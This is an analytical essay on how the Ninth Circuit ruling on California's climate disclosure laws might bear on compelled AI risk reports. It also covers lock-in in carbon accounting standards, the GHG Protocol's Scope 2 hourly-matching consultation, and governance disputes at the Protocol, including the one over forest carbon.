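Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. She wrote that such disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). Companies do not have to accept blame for their emissions or endorse the state's climate policy. The majority did not decide whether the more lenient Zauderer test applied, because the requirement passed intermediate scrutiny.

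California offered three reasons for the law. The majority accepted that the state had a substantial interest in two of them, giving investors accurate data and reducing emissions. For emissions, it credited studies that found cuts of 7 to 8 per cent. It rejected the third, preventing misleading green claims, because, as Morrison Foerster explains, the state had not shown that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. The majority did not think the law had to be as narrow as the challengers wanted. They had argued that California could have covered only listed companies or estimated the emissions itself.

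The Scope 3 reporting requirement failed because the emissions come from other businesses and customers. The majority found such figures "insufficiently tethered to the reporting entity's own operations and capital transactions" to count as commercial speech, so California had to show under strict scrutiny that nothing less burdensome would work. A company would have to collect data from its suppliers and customers or use industry averages. The majority thought neither method accurate enough to justify the requirement when the state could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. California had also offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

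The majority's view that Scope 3 emissions are too remote from investors' decisions is questionable. IFRS S2, which the ISSB wrote for investors, requires companies to disclose them. For a maker of petrol cars, emissions from the cars it sells are a reasonable guide to how much it would lose if governments raised fuel taxes. The finding that the state lacked evidence is harder to dispute, because the best-designed disclosure studies measured emissions at industrial sites.

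SB 261 failed for a different reason. It would make companies predict how future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage might affect them, and explain how climate change should influence their strategy. The majority considered these subjective judgements on a politically contested subject. California could instead have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly. Companies could have used their own wording under SB 261, but that did not save the law, because the state still decided which questions they had to answer.

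### What the ruling leaves open

The judges were ruling on a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a lawsuit continues. They decided only who was likely to win, and both sides can still bring evidence to the district court. That court must also decide whether Scope 3 is severable, meaning whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. According to Akin's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*, Nguyen had asked California's lawyer at the hearing whether the state would support sending this question back to the district court.

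When part of a law is invalid, California courts generally ask whether they can remove those words cleanly, whether the rest works by itself, and whether the legislature would have passed the rest alone. The first two questions favour the state, since SB 253 defines each scope separately and companies owed their first Scope 1 and 2 reports a year before any Scope 3 report. The third is less certain, because Scope 3 emissions often make up most of a company's footprint and covering them was one of the law's most ambitious features.

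Judge Mark Bennett dissented from part of the panel's ruling, which makes further review more likely. WilmerHale put the deadline for asking a larger panel of the court to rehear the case at about 23 November. The Dispute Index's timeline, updated that day, listed nothing after the ruling. The challengers may also go to the Supreme Court. The Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* shows that they applied there in November 2025 and withdrew the application after the Ninth Circuit put SB 261 on hold.

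### How an accounting boundary became a constitutional one

WRI and WBCSD designed the scopes to limit double counting, not to separate facts from opinions. California copied the categories into SB 253, the challengers contested them, and the judges ruled on each one separately. A brief defending the laws in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* argues that the state's use of longstanding disclosure standards counts in the laws' favour. That history helped California with Scopes 1 and 2 at most. It did not help with Scope 3, which comes from the same source.

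The court's distinction does not perfectly match the Protocol's. Scope 2 emissions also come from facilities run by others, and companies usually estimate them with averages. The company's own part is its electricity use, which it can read from a meter. But a company can similarly calculate the emissions from its staff's flights, using the distance on each ticket. The Protocol puts business travel in Scope 3, so California cannot require that figure for now. A narrower law that covered only the Scope 3 categories a company can calculate from its own purchase records might do better in court, though a court could still regard the flights as the airline's conduct.

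The boundary also makes what a state can constitutionally require depend on how a company is structured. Under the ruling, a state could compel a company like DHL's Nordic express business, which left most of the driving to partner firms, to publish only about 2 per cent of its total emissions. If the company bought the lorries and employed the drivers, most of the rest would move into Scope 1 and the state could require the company to publish them, although the emissions and their relevance to investors would be much the same.

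A new edition of the Protocol could move emissions between scopes, but it could not settle their constitutional status. The majority asked whether the figures concerned the company's own operations, and a later court could ask the same question about any category, however WRI and WBCSD label it.

### Implications for compulsory AI risk reports

xAI v. Bonta is the most direct test of an AI disclosure law so far. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, is challenging California's AB 2013, which has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. According to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), the company mainly argues that the law forces it to speak and to disclose trade secrets. On 4 March 2026, a judge refused to block the law, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid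 to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

The outcome of such a case can depend on the level of scrutiny, as Lawfare points out. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports California in the appeal, argues in *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. Sanchez helps California somewhat, because a summary of training data describes what the developer itself did. But the majority also relied on the link between emissions and investment, whereas a state defending AB 2013 would more naturally point to the interests of the product's users. Trade secrets are a separate problem that Sanchez does not address.

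AB 2013 concerns data rather than danger, so even a clear win for California would not settle whether a state can compel reports on AI risk. Any answer drawn from Sanchez is an inference from a preliminary ruling about another industry. Its reasoning suggests that the parts of such a report would fare differently:

| What a developer would have to publish | Closest parallel in Sanchez | Probable treatment |
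|---|---|---|
| Tests it ran, the scores, and incidents it recorded | Scopes 1 and 2 | Easier to defend, as facts about its own work |
| Harm that customers cause with its model | Scope 3 | Doubtful, since the conduct and much of the data belong to others |
| The chance that its model contributes to a catastrophe | SB 261 | Doubtful, as a prediction on a contested subject |

A single sentence in a risk report can contain both fact and judgement. A model's score of 60 per cent on a set of biology questions is a fact, but whether that score makes the model dangerous is a judgement. A framework that ties safety measures to danger levels depends on such judgements. A state could require disclosure of the score and the method with less legal risk than disclosure of the conclusion, but most readers would learn little from the score alone.

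Courts ruled similarly in earlier cases about online platforms. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Judge Milan Smith, 2024), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. According to Legal Newsline, the same court also kept in place a block on part of a California child-safety law, which required mitigating the risk of exposing children to harmful material. This case is perhaps the closest precedent for AI because the requirement involved written risk assessments. In Colorado, Judge William Martínez (2025) blocked a law that made platforms warn minors about the alleged health effects of social media, in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

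All three concerned businesses that host or publish other people's speech, and a report on whether a model can help someone build a weapon is further from that kind of activity. A state would also have stronger arguments than California had for Scope 3. Preventing mass casualties is more obviously a compelling interest than informing investors, and no outsider can estimate what an unreleased model does in the developer's own tests, whereas California can estimate a supply chain's emissions from industry averages. Challengers would reply that leading AI companies already publish risk frameworks and test results voluntarily, and the majority in Sanchez treated voluntary reporting as a less burdensome alternative.

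They could also argue, as the majority did about SB 261, that the state should regulate the danger directly. A law requiring a safety test before release would restrict a developer far more than a duty to publish its opinion of the risk, but it might face a weaker free speech objection because it governs conduct. If courts extend Sanchez in this way, legislators who chose disclosure as the milder option could find it harder to defend than direct regulation.

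## What lock-in means and how far carbon accounting shows it

A court that strikes down a duty to report under the GHG Protocol does not give companies a better way to count emissions. Most large companies that disclose their emissions still use the Protocol's 2004 standard, whose faults are well known. One explanation is lock-in, where users stay with a standard even though they would all be better off if they switched to another together. A simpler explanation is that the standard suits them. The Protocol's current revision of its electricity rules helps test these explanations because about 1,100 organisations have put their preferences on record.

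### Where the idea comes from

The economic historian Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with an essay on the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because offices owned QWERTY machines, which gave offices a reason to keep buying them. Hardly anyone switched to a rival layout, Dvorak, although in US Navy tests from the 1940s that David cited, typists who retrained on it recovered the cost within ten days of work.

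In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance can produce such a result. In his model, people choose one at a time between two technologies, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. A run of early choices can give one technology so large a lead that even people who would have preferred the other pick it. The leading technology may serve everyone worse in the long run than the other would have.

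Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in 1985 whether firms could stay stuck even when they all preferred the alternative. They found that firms with the same preferences will switch if they know they share them. Firms get stuck when each is unsure whether the others would follow, so none wants to go first. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia.

Lock-in requires an alternative that users would prefer even after paying to switch, so wide use of a standard does not prove it. According to GHG Protocol, more than 22,000 companies disclosed through CDP in 2025, up from fewer than 5,000 in 2014, but a good standard would also be popular. Companies also gain from using the same method as their suppliers and auditors, just as British drivers gain from all keeping left. Those drivers are not locked in, because they would gain nothing by all moving to the right.

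Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that this happens often. In 1990 they argued that the Navy tests were badly designed, that Dvorak was probably involved in them, and that a later government study found no case for retraining. They also object more broadly that a standard that lasts may be good enough, because the gain from a better one is smaller than the cost of changing. If the gain were large, somebody could profit by organising the move.

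### A model with 100 firms

Suppose 100 firms use an old standard. It is worth 10 to each firm plus 1 per user, so each firm gets 10 + 100 = 110. A new standard is worth 40 plus 1 per user, and switching to it costs a firm 5.

| Situation | Value to a firm that switches | Value if nobody switches |
|---|---|---|
| One firm switches alone | 40 + 1 − 5 = 36 | 110 |
| All 100 switch together | 40 + 100 − 5 = 135 | 110 |
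| All switch, but the law penalises leaving the old standard by 30 | 135 − 30 = 105 | 110 |

Without the penalty, every firm would gain 25 from a joint move, but a firm that moved alone would lose 74. If *k* other firms have already switched, the next firm gets 36 + *k* by switching and 110 − *k* by staying. These are equal when *k* is 37, so once 38 firms have switched, each remaining firm gains by switching too.

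Liebowitz and Margolis's organiser could therefore solve the problem by paying firms to switch. The first firm would need 74 to cover its loss, the second 72, and so on down to 2 for the 37th, a total of 1,406. The joint gain is 2,500, so a sponsor who could charge the firms for the new standard would make a profit. But the GHG Protocol gives its standards away, and a rival would have trouble charging for one. A sponsor of a better carbon standard would have to pay for the switch out of conviction or for some other commercial reason.

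The legal penalty of 30 exceeds the gain of 25 from moving together, so even firms that trusted each other completely would stay with the old standard. The penalty could be a fine or the cost of keeping a second set of accounts for the regulator. Only a change in the law can then make the move worthwhile. A law that requires the new standard from a fixed date would also help with coordination, because each firm would know that the others had to move.

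The model assumes that all firms want the same thing. Farrell and Saloner found that talking beforehand can help firms switch to a new standard when they agree, but can make them more hesitant when they disagree. So the first thing to check in the carbon case is whether firms agree.

### What hourly matching would change

Under the market-based method, companies now match certificates to their electricity use by the year. Companies can buy these certificates from anywhere in a market as large as the United States and Canada combined, according to GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*.

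The revision would add a requirement for hourly matching, meaning that a certificate would count only against electricity used in the hour the power was generated. It would also require deliverability, meaning that the generator would have to be on a grid that could plausibly supply the company's site.

Suppose a factory draws a constant 1 MW, or 24 MWh a day, and buys certificates for 24 MWh of solar power that the panels produce evenly over eight hours. Over the whole day, the certificates cover 100 per cent of the factory's use, and it reports zero emissions for its electricity. But in each sunny hour the panels produce 3 MWh and the factory uses only 1 MWh. Matched hour by hour, the certificates cover 8 of the 24 MWh, or 33 per cent.

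The other 16 MWh would need a different source, such as wind power at night or solar power from a battery. Otherwise the factory would use the residual mix factor of 0.5 tonnes per MWh, which would add 8 tonnes a day, or 2,920 tonnes a year, to an account that now shows none. The factory would also have 16 MWh of solar certificates it could not use, for hours when other buyers might already have plenty.

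GHG Protocol proposed several ways to soften the change. Companies below a size or consumption threshold could keep matching by the year. An initial analysis suggested that this would exempt most companies that report to CDP while still covering the vast majority of electricity use. Companies without hourly meter readings could estimate their consumption from standard profiles or spread it evenly across the day. A legacy clause could protect contracts signed under the old rules.

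### Who supports the change and who opposes it

A working group of about 45 experts spent two years on the proposals, and the Protocol's Independent Standards Board sent them out for comment from October 2025 to January 2026. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) gives the ratings by type of respondent. Those not shown in this table were neutral:

| Respondents | Support hourly matching | Little or no support | Support deliverability | Little or no support |
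|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22% | 70% | 30% | 59% |
| Companies | 12% | 82% | 19% | 71% |
| Industry groups | 12% | 82% | 13% | 71% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 26% | 62% | 29% | 61% |
| Non-profits | 49% | 45% | 55% | 36% |
| Academics | 48% | 45% | 46% | 39% |
| Data and software providers | 81% | 19% | 80% | 15% |

Anyone could respond, and companies made up nearly half of those who rated hourly matching, so the overall figures are not a representative poll of everyone with a stake in the result. But leaving out companies and industry groups raises support for hourly matching only to about 36 per cent. Responses also followed respondents' interests, which is a reason to look at the arguments as well as the totals. Many companies would have to report higher emissions under the new rules, while software providers could sell the tools for hourly accounts.

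Nearly all the supporters objected that a company can now claim to run on solar power at night. They also expected hourly matching to reward batteries, flexible demand and plants that generate when clean power is scarce. Some raised deliverability, citing reports that Norway exports certificates to the rest of Europe for far more electricity than its cables could carry.

Opponents feared that companies would stop buying clean power if the rules became too costly. For example, a retailer with hundreds of small shops can now pool their demand to sign one contract large enough to finance a wind farm. If it had to buy power for each shop on that shop's own grid, the demand on each grid might be too small for such a contract, and the retailer might buy cheap certificates instead. Respondents from poorer countries worried about the supply of local certificates. In Bangladesh, by one account, these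 fell 65 per cent short of what companies consumed.

Others questioned whether the new figures would be more accurate, since nobody can trace electricity through a shared grid at any time scale. Brander's objection to the draft was similar. Some respondents wanted a stricter rule requiring certificates to come from newer plants. The modelling studies that supporters cite often combine such a rule with hourly matching and deliverability, but GHG Protocol had left it out. In its account of the research, GHG Protocol also concedes that annual matching can be effective and cheaper in some circumstances.

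The consultation helps to test for lock-in because GHG Protocol proposed a requirement for all large organisations, so a company that rated it was judging something close to a joint move. Every firm in the model would have welcomed such a move, but 82 per cent of companies in the consultation gave it little or no support. They may have exaggerated their objections to get a milder rule, but on its face this is evidence that most of them prefer the present method and are not trapped in it.

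Companies' preference for a method doesn't settle whether it is good enough. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument works best when the people who choose a standard also bear the consequences. In carbon accounting, companies choose how to count, while investors and the public have to rely on the figures. A method can therefore suit companies even if it misleads the people relying on their figures, and a vote among companies will not reveal the problem. This problem is serious, but it is different from lock-in.

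### Sunk costs and long contracts

Respondents gave better evidence of lock-in when they discussed the burden of changing. Companies that expected more work and expense were less likely to support hourly matching, so some opponents may object to the switch rather than to hourly matching itself. Some respondents had power purchase agreements that run until 2040, in portfolios worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A few said that a single 10- to 15-year contract can take thousands of staff hours to negotiate and manage.

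A company cannot recover what it has already spent under either rule, so the loss that matters to its decision is what it would give up by changing, such as being able to count a contract in its reported emissions for the next ten years. Respondents warned that some companies might have to write down the value of old contracts if those contracts no longer counted. Renegotiating a contract would require the generator's consent and could give the generator a chance to leave the deal.

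A legacy clause would remove much of this cost, and 90 per cent of those who rated the idea supported it, including most academics and non-profits. But it would keep the old rules in use. Two companies with the same electricity use could report different emissions for years because one signed its contract earlier. Some energy firms wanted the clause to cover the wind farm for its working life of 20 to 30 years, rather than cover the contract. Others feared a rush to sign weak contracts before the deadline.

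The Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an American association for company secretaries and other governance staff, similarly urged GHG Protocol to avoid changes that could undermine established ways of buying renewable power. Past purchases can thus give buyers a reason to defend the rules they bought under.

Uncertainty about the rules can also delay purchases. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that fewer companies have signed power purchase agreements this year. John Powers, a former renewables executive at Schneider Electric, attributes this partly to high prices driven by data centre demand and partly to buyers waiting for the new rules.

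### Two measures instead of one

The Protocol has responded by looking for a way to give both sides a number. GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), the minutes of a July meeting, describes two theories of how buying clean power helps the climate. In the first, strict rules on time, place and new plants direct money to the capacity grids lack. In the second, annual matching across wide areas keeps the market cheap and open, so more money flows into renewables overall.

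In an informal poll, a supermajority of the board favoured developing two market-based measures, each with its own requirements and permitted claims. The board, from which Cullenward had recently resigned, made no formal decision. It also left open whether companies would have to report both measures, either one, or only the first. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) confirms that the working group must now develop the approach.

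Tim Mohin, the Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis that a plurality of respondents want a more rigorous standard. The ratings for hourly matching don't support his claim, although many respondents accepted deliverability in principle and asked for wider boundaries. Gavin McCormick of WattTime, a non-profit that measures the effect of electricity use on emissions, sees a third option besides strict and lax rules. He thinks companies could achieve more at lower cost by paying for clean power on the dirtiest grids, wherever the companies themselves operate.

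Having two measures would make agreement easier, much as the three boundary options did in 2001. It would also let a company highlight whichever figure looks better, unless the Protocol or a regulator decides which one counts towards a target. The plan is an ambiguous test of lock-in because the old method might survive under a new name, but companies that want hourly figures would no longer have to wait for the others.

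### The work on actions and market instruments

McCormick's option belongs to a separate project, called Actions and Market Instruments. It covers things a company does or pays for that its ordinary account does not capture. GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) considers four statements that a company could publish side by side:

| Statement | What it would contain |
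|---|---|
| Physical inventory | Emissions in Scopes 1, 2 and 3, based on physical flows or the average of a shared supply |
| Market-based inventory | Emissions allocated according to contracts and certificates |
| Impact statement | The estimated change in global emissions that an action caused |
| Other indicators | Measures not expressed in tonnes, such as money spent on climate projects |

Suppose a company pays for low-carbon aviation fuel, but the fuel goes into planes at an airport its staff never use. Its physical inventory would still show the average emissions of the fuel used on its own flights. Its market-based inventory could credit it with the cleaner fuel. The impact statement would estimate how much lower global emissions were because of the payment.

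The last of these figures depends on a baseline that nobody can observe, so a company could inflate it by assuming that little would have happened otherwise. The white paper would therefore keep the statements separate. In its interim advice, GHG Protocol (2026) also tells companies not to net one category against another. Respondents to an early request for information broadly supported the market-based inventory and the impact statement but were divided over the other indicators, which the working group has set aside for now.

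The proposal would change corporate reports considerably, since the Protocol does not currently let companies use such certificates to calculate Scope 1 or Scope 3 emissions. But it would keep the physical inventory as the foundation. Additions like this meet less resistance than replacements because nobody has to give up an existing figure. The proposal would make reports longer, and it might spread weak certificates from electricity to fuel, steel and farm products. GHG Protocol has not yet written the quality rules that would prevent this.

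### Rival methods

Some critics want to replace the scopes. In 2021 the accounting scholars Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna proposed E-liability, a method that treats emissions like a cost that passes from seller to buyer. *From green goals to black ink* (Tsai 2025), a paper for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, recommends a version called E-ledgers.

In a hypothetical example, a mine emits 10 tonnes and sells all its ore to a steelmaker. The steelmaker emits 90 tonnes of its own, so its ledger shows 100. It sells half its steel to a carmaker and passes on 50 tonnes with it. The carmaker emits 5 tonnes and passes 55 to its customers. Every tonne has one holder at a time, which avoids the double counting that the scopes allow.

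This would suit a charge on imports, which needs a figure for each batch of steel rather than for the company that made it. Tsai argues that the Protocol's familiarity could keep people using a system designed for another purpose. But the ledger has problems too. Small suppliers may not be able to keep one, firms may not want to reveal so much about their products, and emissions from disposal are hard to trace. A ledger records gas already emitted, so the carmaker's would omit emissions from the fuel its cars will burn, which Scope 3 includes.

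Carbon Measures, a coalition of companies that includes ExxonMobil, has promoted a ledger-based system since October 2025. Its members could act as the sponsor in the model, because large firms can ask their suppliers to join them. Some may also prefer a method that leaves out emissions from the later use of the fuel they sell. A switch by such firms would therefore be weak evidence that everyone gains from the method, though their motive wouldn't make the method wrong.

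People can still propose and fund rivals to the scopes, but that doesn't mean users can leave. A company that adopted E-ledgers today would still need its Scope 1, 2 and 3 figures for regulators and lenders. For now, E-ledgers are most likely to spread in uses that the scopes fit poorly, as facility accounts did in emissions trading.

### How the law affects the next edition

The second edition of the corporate standard, published in 2004, is the best candidate for lock-in. GHG Protocol had expected to publish revised Scope 2 rules in late 2027, but now plans to include them in a joint standard with ISO. It plans to hold a public consultation on the joint standard in the second quarter of 2027 and publish it in the last quarter of 2028. It has not scheduled a second consultation on Scope 2 alone. Trellis reports that GHG Protocol also postponed a draft of the main corporate standard that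 was due in 2026. If the plan holds, the third edition will appear 24 years after the second.

Even then, IFRS S2 will still name the 2004 edition. The accounting firm KPMG points out that the ISSB and the European Commission would each have to consult on whether and when to adopt the new text. Until they adopt it, a company that prefers the new standard may have to keep two sets of figures. Keeping two sets is the penalty in the model, although nobody has measured whether it outweighs the benefits of switching.

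Since 2004, however, the Protocol has supplemented its text with the Scope 2 and Scope 3 documents, updated its list of gases in 2013, and published rules on land use and carbon removal in 2026. The reliefs in IFRS S2 and California's power to review alternatives may make it easier for some companies to leave the Protocol, but they depend on a public authority's choice and do not help a company that simply prefers another method.

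The law probably doesn't explain why the market-based method survives, either. GHG Protocol notes that IFRS S2 requires only the location-based figure for Scope 2. Companies rely on the market-based method mainly because voluntary target programmes accept it, and these programmes can change their rules without legislation, as the Science Based Targets initiative has already done. Its new standard makes hourly matching optional for now, according to Trellis, but Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that large energy users will have to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation by the hour.

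### How to tell lock-in from satisfaction

A survey could distinguish locked-in companies from satisfied ones by asking each whether it would switch if 10, 50 or 90 per cent of other companies had done so and regulators accepted the result. A locked-in company would change its answer from no to yes as the percentage rose, while a satisfied company would refuse at every level. The Scope 2 consultation can't fully distinguish them because it asked about a compulsory rule and mixed the merits of that rule with the cost of switching to it.

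How companies behave would be more convincing evidence than a survey. Many large companies will have to collect hourly data anyway for the new disclosures. If they then accept hourly matching for their main Scope 2 figure, cost was probably holding them back. If they still resist, they probably prefer the result that annual matching gives them.

The next edition of the Corporate Standard could let researchers test whether laws that cite the 2004 edition keep companies from switching. After 2028, some jurisdictions may accept the new edition while others still require the old one. Researchers could compare similar companies in the two groups, preferably subsidiaries of the same multinational. If companies switch only where the law allows it, the legal requirement is keeping the rest on the old edition. If few switch even where they can, researchers would need to check whether companies are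 waiting for one another before concluding that they are content with the old edition.

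## Who decides what a private standard says once law relies on it

Companies that must report under California's SB 253 can't stop using the GHG Protocol if they dislike it, as they could with a voluntary standard. They have to accept what it requires or persuade the state to change the law. In June 2026 the chair of the Protocol's Steering Committee described a move from voluntary to mandatory accounting and said that some 70 jurisdictions now require carbon disclosure, according to GHG Protocol's *Steering Committee* (2026), the minutes of that meeting. Some of those jurisdictions use their own schemes instead of the Protocol. That summer, two scientists resigned from posts connected with the Protocol over its handling of a rule on how to count the carbon in forests.

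### Legitimacy and capture

A private rule-maker has legitimacy if the people its rules affect, including those who lose a particular decision, have good reason to accept its right to decide. Outsiders can check for some of those reasons, such as whether affected groups have seats on the body, whether it publishes its votes and arguments, and whether someone independent hears complaints. They can also look at whether the losing side keeps taking part, because people who trust a process usually do.

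Capture means that an interest group has enough influence over a rule-maker to make its decisions serve the group at the expense of the rule-maker's stated purpose. Capture is hard to observe because a rule that suits an industry may also be correct. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards bodies in the United States, does not allow any single interest category to hold a majority of seats on the body that agrees a standard. Breaches of procedure that repeatedly help the same side are stronger signs of capture than a majority of seats, as are decisions that contradict the body's own criteria.

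### How the Protocol makes a standard

Four bodies have run the GHG Protocol since 2024. Cullenward (2026), in *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol*, sets out how they produce a standard:

1. The Independent Standards Board approves a plan, and the Steering Committee approves the start of work.
2. The Board usually appoints a technical working group of outside experts. The current groups have between 17 and 63 members, who should come in roughly balanced numbers from research, civil society, business and government.
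3. The secretariat, whose 37 staff all work for WRI or WBCSD, manages the group and drafts the text. If the experts cannot agree, they may send the Board competing proposals.
4. The Board chooses, and can put drafts out for public comment first. Final approval needs the votes of at least two-thirds of its members. Its criteria put scientific integrity first, and it must explain its decision in a document called a Basis for Conclusions.
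5. The Steering Committee ratifies the standard. It checks only whether the other bodies followed the procedure, not whether the content is right.

The Board had 11 members in April 2026, so a standard needed eight votes and any four members could block it. The Steering Committee has no vote on content, but it appoints and removes Board members and approves the procedure that it later checks.

Several organisations also send non-voting observers to the Board. Cullenward knew of no public record of who they were, but GHG Protocol has since released minutes that list EFRAG, ISO and the ISSB. EFRAG, which advises the EU, and the ISSB, which wrote IFRS S2, can therefore follow the work before deciding whether to use it. The minutes for January, April and early June 2026 list nobody from California, although its law gives the Protocol the most direct power over companies' duties.

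### Who holds the seats

Cullenward classified the members of both governing bodies by their current affiliations:

| Category | Independent Standards Board | Steering Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Business or finance | 5 | 8 |
| Academia or research | 4 | 0 |
| Environmental NGO | 0 | 2 |
| Government or standards | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

The Board passes ANSI's test and the Steering Committee fails it, though whether the test should apply to a committee that does not vote on content is debatable. Some of Cullenward's classifications are also debatable. He counts the manager of Canada's public pension fund as business, but business would hold seven of the 11 Steering Committee seats even without it. He puts Gold Standard, which sets rules for carbon credits, in the government and standards category. If it counted as business instead, business would have a majority on the Board.

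His main worry about the Board is that, without environmental groups, disagreements tend to set business members directly against scientists, who then look like one more interest group. If environmental groups were present, scientists could advise both sides of a dispute. His concern about the Steering Committee is that it has no researcher to judge whether the Board put scientific integrity first.

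The number of seats held by business members cannot show that they act together. The business members of the Board work for Samsung Electronics, Dow, LEGO, Moody's and an investment firm, which may share few interests on a question such as forestry.

### Secret ballots, missing minutes and private complaints

Nobody can check how the business members voted, because the Board uses secret ballots and does not attribute votes even in internal meetings. Secrecy lets a company's employee vote against the company's interests, but it also prevents the public from seeing whether the scientists were outvoted on a scientific question. Cullenward points out that members of public regulatory bodies normally vote in the open.

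The Board's rules require it to publish minutes. It began meeting in September 2024 and by April 2026 had published none. It has since started to do so, but slowly. GHG Protocol's June 2025 minutes were approved on 9 June 2026. The minutes give vote totals without names.

Cullenward's third criticism is that the Protocol handles complaints from its own Board members less openly than complaints from outsiders. Under a procedure from May 2025, it must publish outsiders' complaints and its replies. If a Board member alleges that the Protocol has broken its own rules, the complaint goes to the chair of the Steering Committee "for adjudication". There are no rules on how the chair should decide it, and nothing has to be published. Board members also sign binding non-disclosure agreements, so a member who sees a breach can either complain privately or resign.

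Cullenward was not neutral, because he sat on the Board when he wrote the report and had filed a formal complaint. He disclosed both facts. Anyone can check his seat counts against the members' public biographies. His account of private meetings deserves more caution, except where the minutes and other documents now support it.

### The dispute over forest carbon

His complaint was about forests. The Land Sector and Removals Standard, which the Protocol published in January 2026, was meant to cover companies that own forests or buy wood. Harvesting releases carbon and growing trees absorb it, but the owner doesn't cause all of that growth. For example, extra CO2 in the air makes trees grow faster. The experts had to decide how much of the growth a company may count.

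GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Forest Carbon Accounting Deliberations* (2026) describes two rival methods. Under "managed land proxy plus", a company would record the net change in carbon across an area of managed forest, whatever caused it. It would also publish a separate statement of its impact on forests, and could not subtract forest removals from its fossil fuel emissions. Some industry and non-profit members of the working group supported this method. Most of the group's independent scientists and one non-profit member preferred "activity-based accounting". Under this method, a company would estimate how a harvest changes the carbon in forests and wood products over the next 30 years, compared with a scenario without additional human activity.

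Suppose the trees in a hypothetical forest absorb 100,000 tonnes of CO2 in a year, and loggers take out wood containing the equivalent of 60,000 tonnes. Under the first method, the company that owns the forest reports a removal:

100,000 − 60,000 = 40,000 tonnes removed

Now suppose that products made from the wood still hold 10,000 tonnes after 30 years. One version of the second method ignores both regrowth and the growth the felled trees would have had, so the company reports an emission:

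60,000 − 10,000 = 50,000 tonnes emitted

The two methods therefore disagree about whether the same harvest adds CO2 to the company's account or takes it away.

The first method has serious arguments in its favour. Governments use much the same approach in their national inventories, and it does not require companies to guess what would have happened without them. Annette Cowie, a scientist with the New South Wales government, told SourceMaterial that a company can validly count removals on land it manages in its inventory. Opponents reply that company accounts overlap through Scope 3, while national inventories do not. The method also does not match global carbon budgets, which already allow for the CO2 that forests absorb passively. The Board puts the gap at 6 to 7 billion tonnes a year, about 15 per cent of global CO2 emissions. If companies claimed those removals without setting tougher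 targets, the same benefit would be counted twice.

Fifteen wood producers and buyers tested an earlier version of the first method. Fourteen reported net removals of between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of tonnes a year, and the fifteenth reported emissions equal to its removals. WRI and WBCSD did not validate the figures, and some may cover only part of a company. SourceMaterial's *‘It’s nonsense’* (2026) reports that one American paper company's removals came to 45 million tonnes, more than Sweden emits in a year. Scientists in the working group warned that companies could improve their figures by wasting wood, and that recycled paper would look worse than paper from newly felled trees.

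Vaughan Andrews of the timber company Weyerhaeuser told SourceMaterial that such warnings rest on a misunderstanding of what an inventory is for, because an inventory cannot support a claim that using a product is carbon negative. IKEA said it does not regard harvesting in itself as a climate benefit. These replies are less reassuring because the experience with renewable electricity certificates suggests that many readers do not always keep a company's inventory separate from its marketing.

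### Why the Board could not decide

The Board agreed on several criticisms of the first method. Members thought that a wood product should not be credited with the growth of forests that did not supply the wood, and that the proposed limits on subtracting removals were probably too weak. But they disagreed about whether a separate impact statement would solve the problem, and whether a 30-year projection belongs in an annual account. In June 2025 neither method had two-thirds support, and a plurality of members wanted more information. A smaller group of members then deliberated for months without finding a compromise.

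The Steering Committee decided to publish the standard without forest rules rather than delay the rest of it, according to Eco-Business' *GHG Protocol launches first global standard for reporting agricultural land-use emissions*. The committee had power only over process, but its decision still had a large influence on the result. For now, GHG Protocol asks only that companies choosing to disclose forest carbon be open about their method, according to its *Land Sector and Removals Guidance & Forest Carbon Accounting Request for Information*, so they can use whichever method makes harvesting look best. The American Forest Foundation, a landowners' group, criticised the Protocol in its *AFF Statement on GHG Protocol Land Sector & Removals Standard* (2026) for failing to give guidance after six years of work.

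The dispute over procedure began in April 2025, when Nathan Truitt of the American Forest Foundation, a member of the working group, complained privately to the Protocol. According to SourceMaterial, he alleged that its scientific advisers were biased and unaware of some research, and listed papers by other scientists. The Board's chair, Alexander Bassen, then asked four of those scientists to review the proposals. Cullenward says the Board did not know that their names came from the complaint. reddmonitor published his resignation letter in full in *The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has “delegated forest carbon accounting standards*.

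The four reviewers split evenly between the two methods, so Truitt's list did not produce the result he presumably wanted. He stands by the complaint, but told SourceMaterial that he would have preferred a public debate and had objected to who was missing from the process, not to who was in it. The episode is good evidence that one side had private access to the people running the process, and weaker evidence of capture, because the Board has not adopted the method that industry favours. But SourceMaterial also reports that IKEA and Weyerhaeuser helped to fund the land-sector work, so the companies had more than one way to influence the process.

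### The complaint and the resignations

Cullenward and Heather Keith, a forest ecologist on the Board, filed their complaint in early 2026. They also objected in writing to the Basis for Conclusions for the land standard. The Board's rules require that document to record members' objections, but Cullenward says the published version left theirs out.

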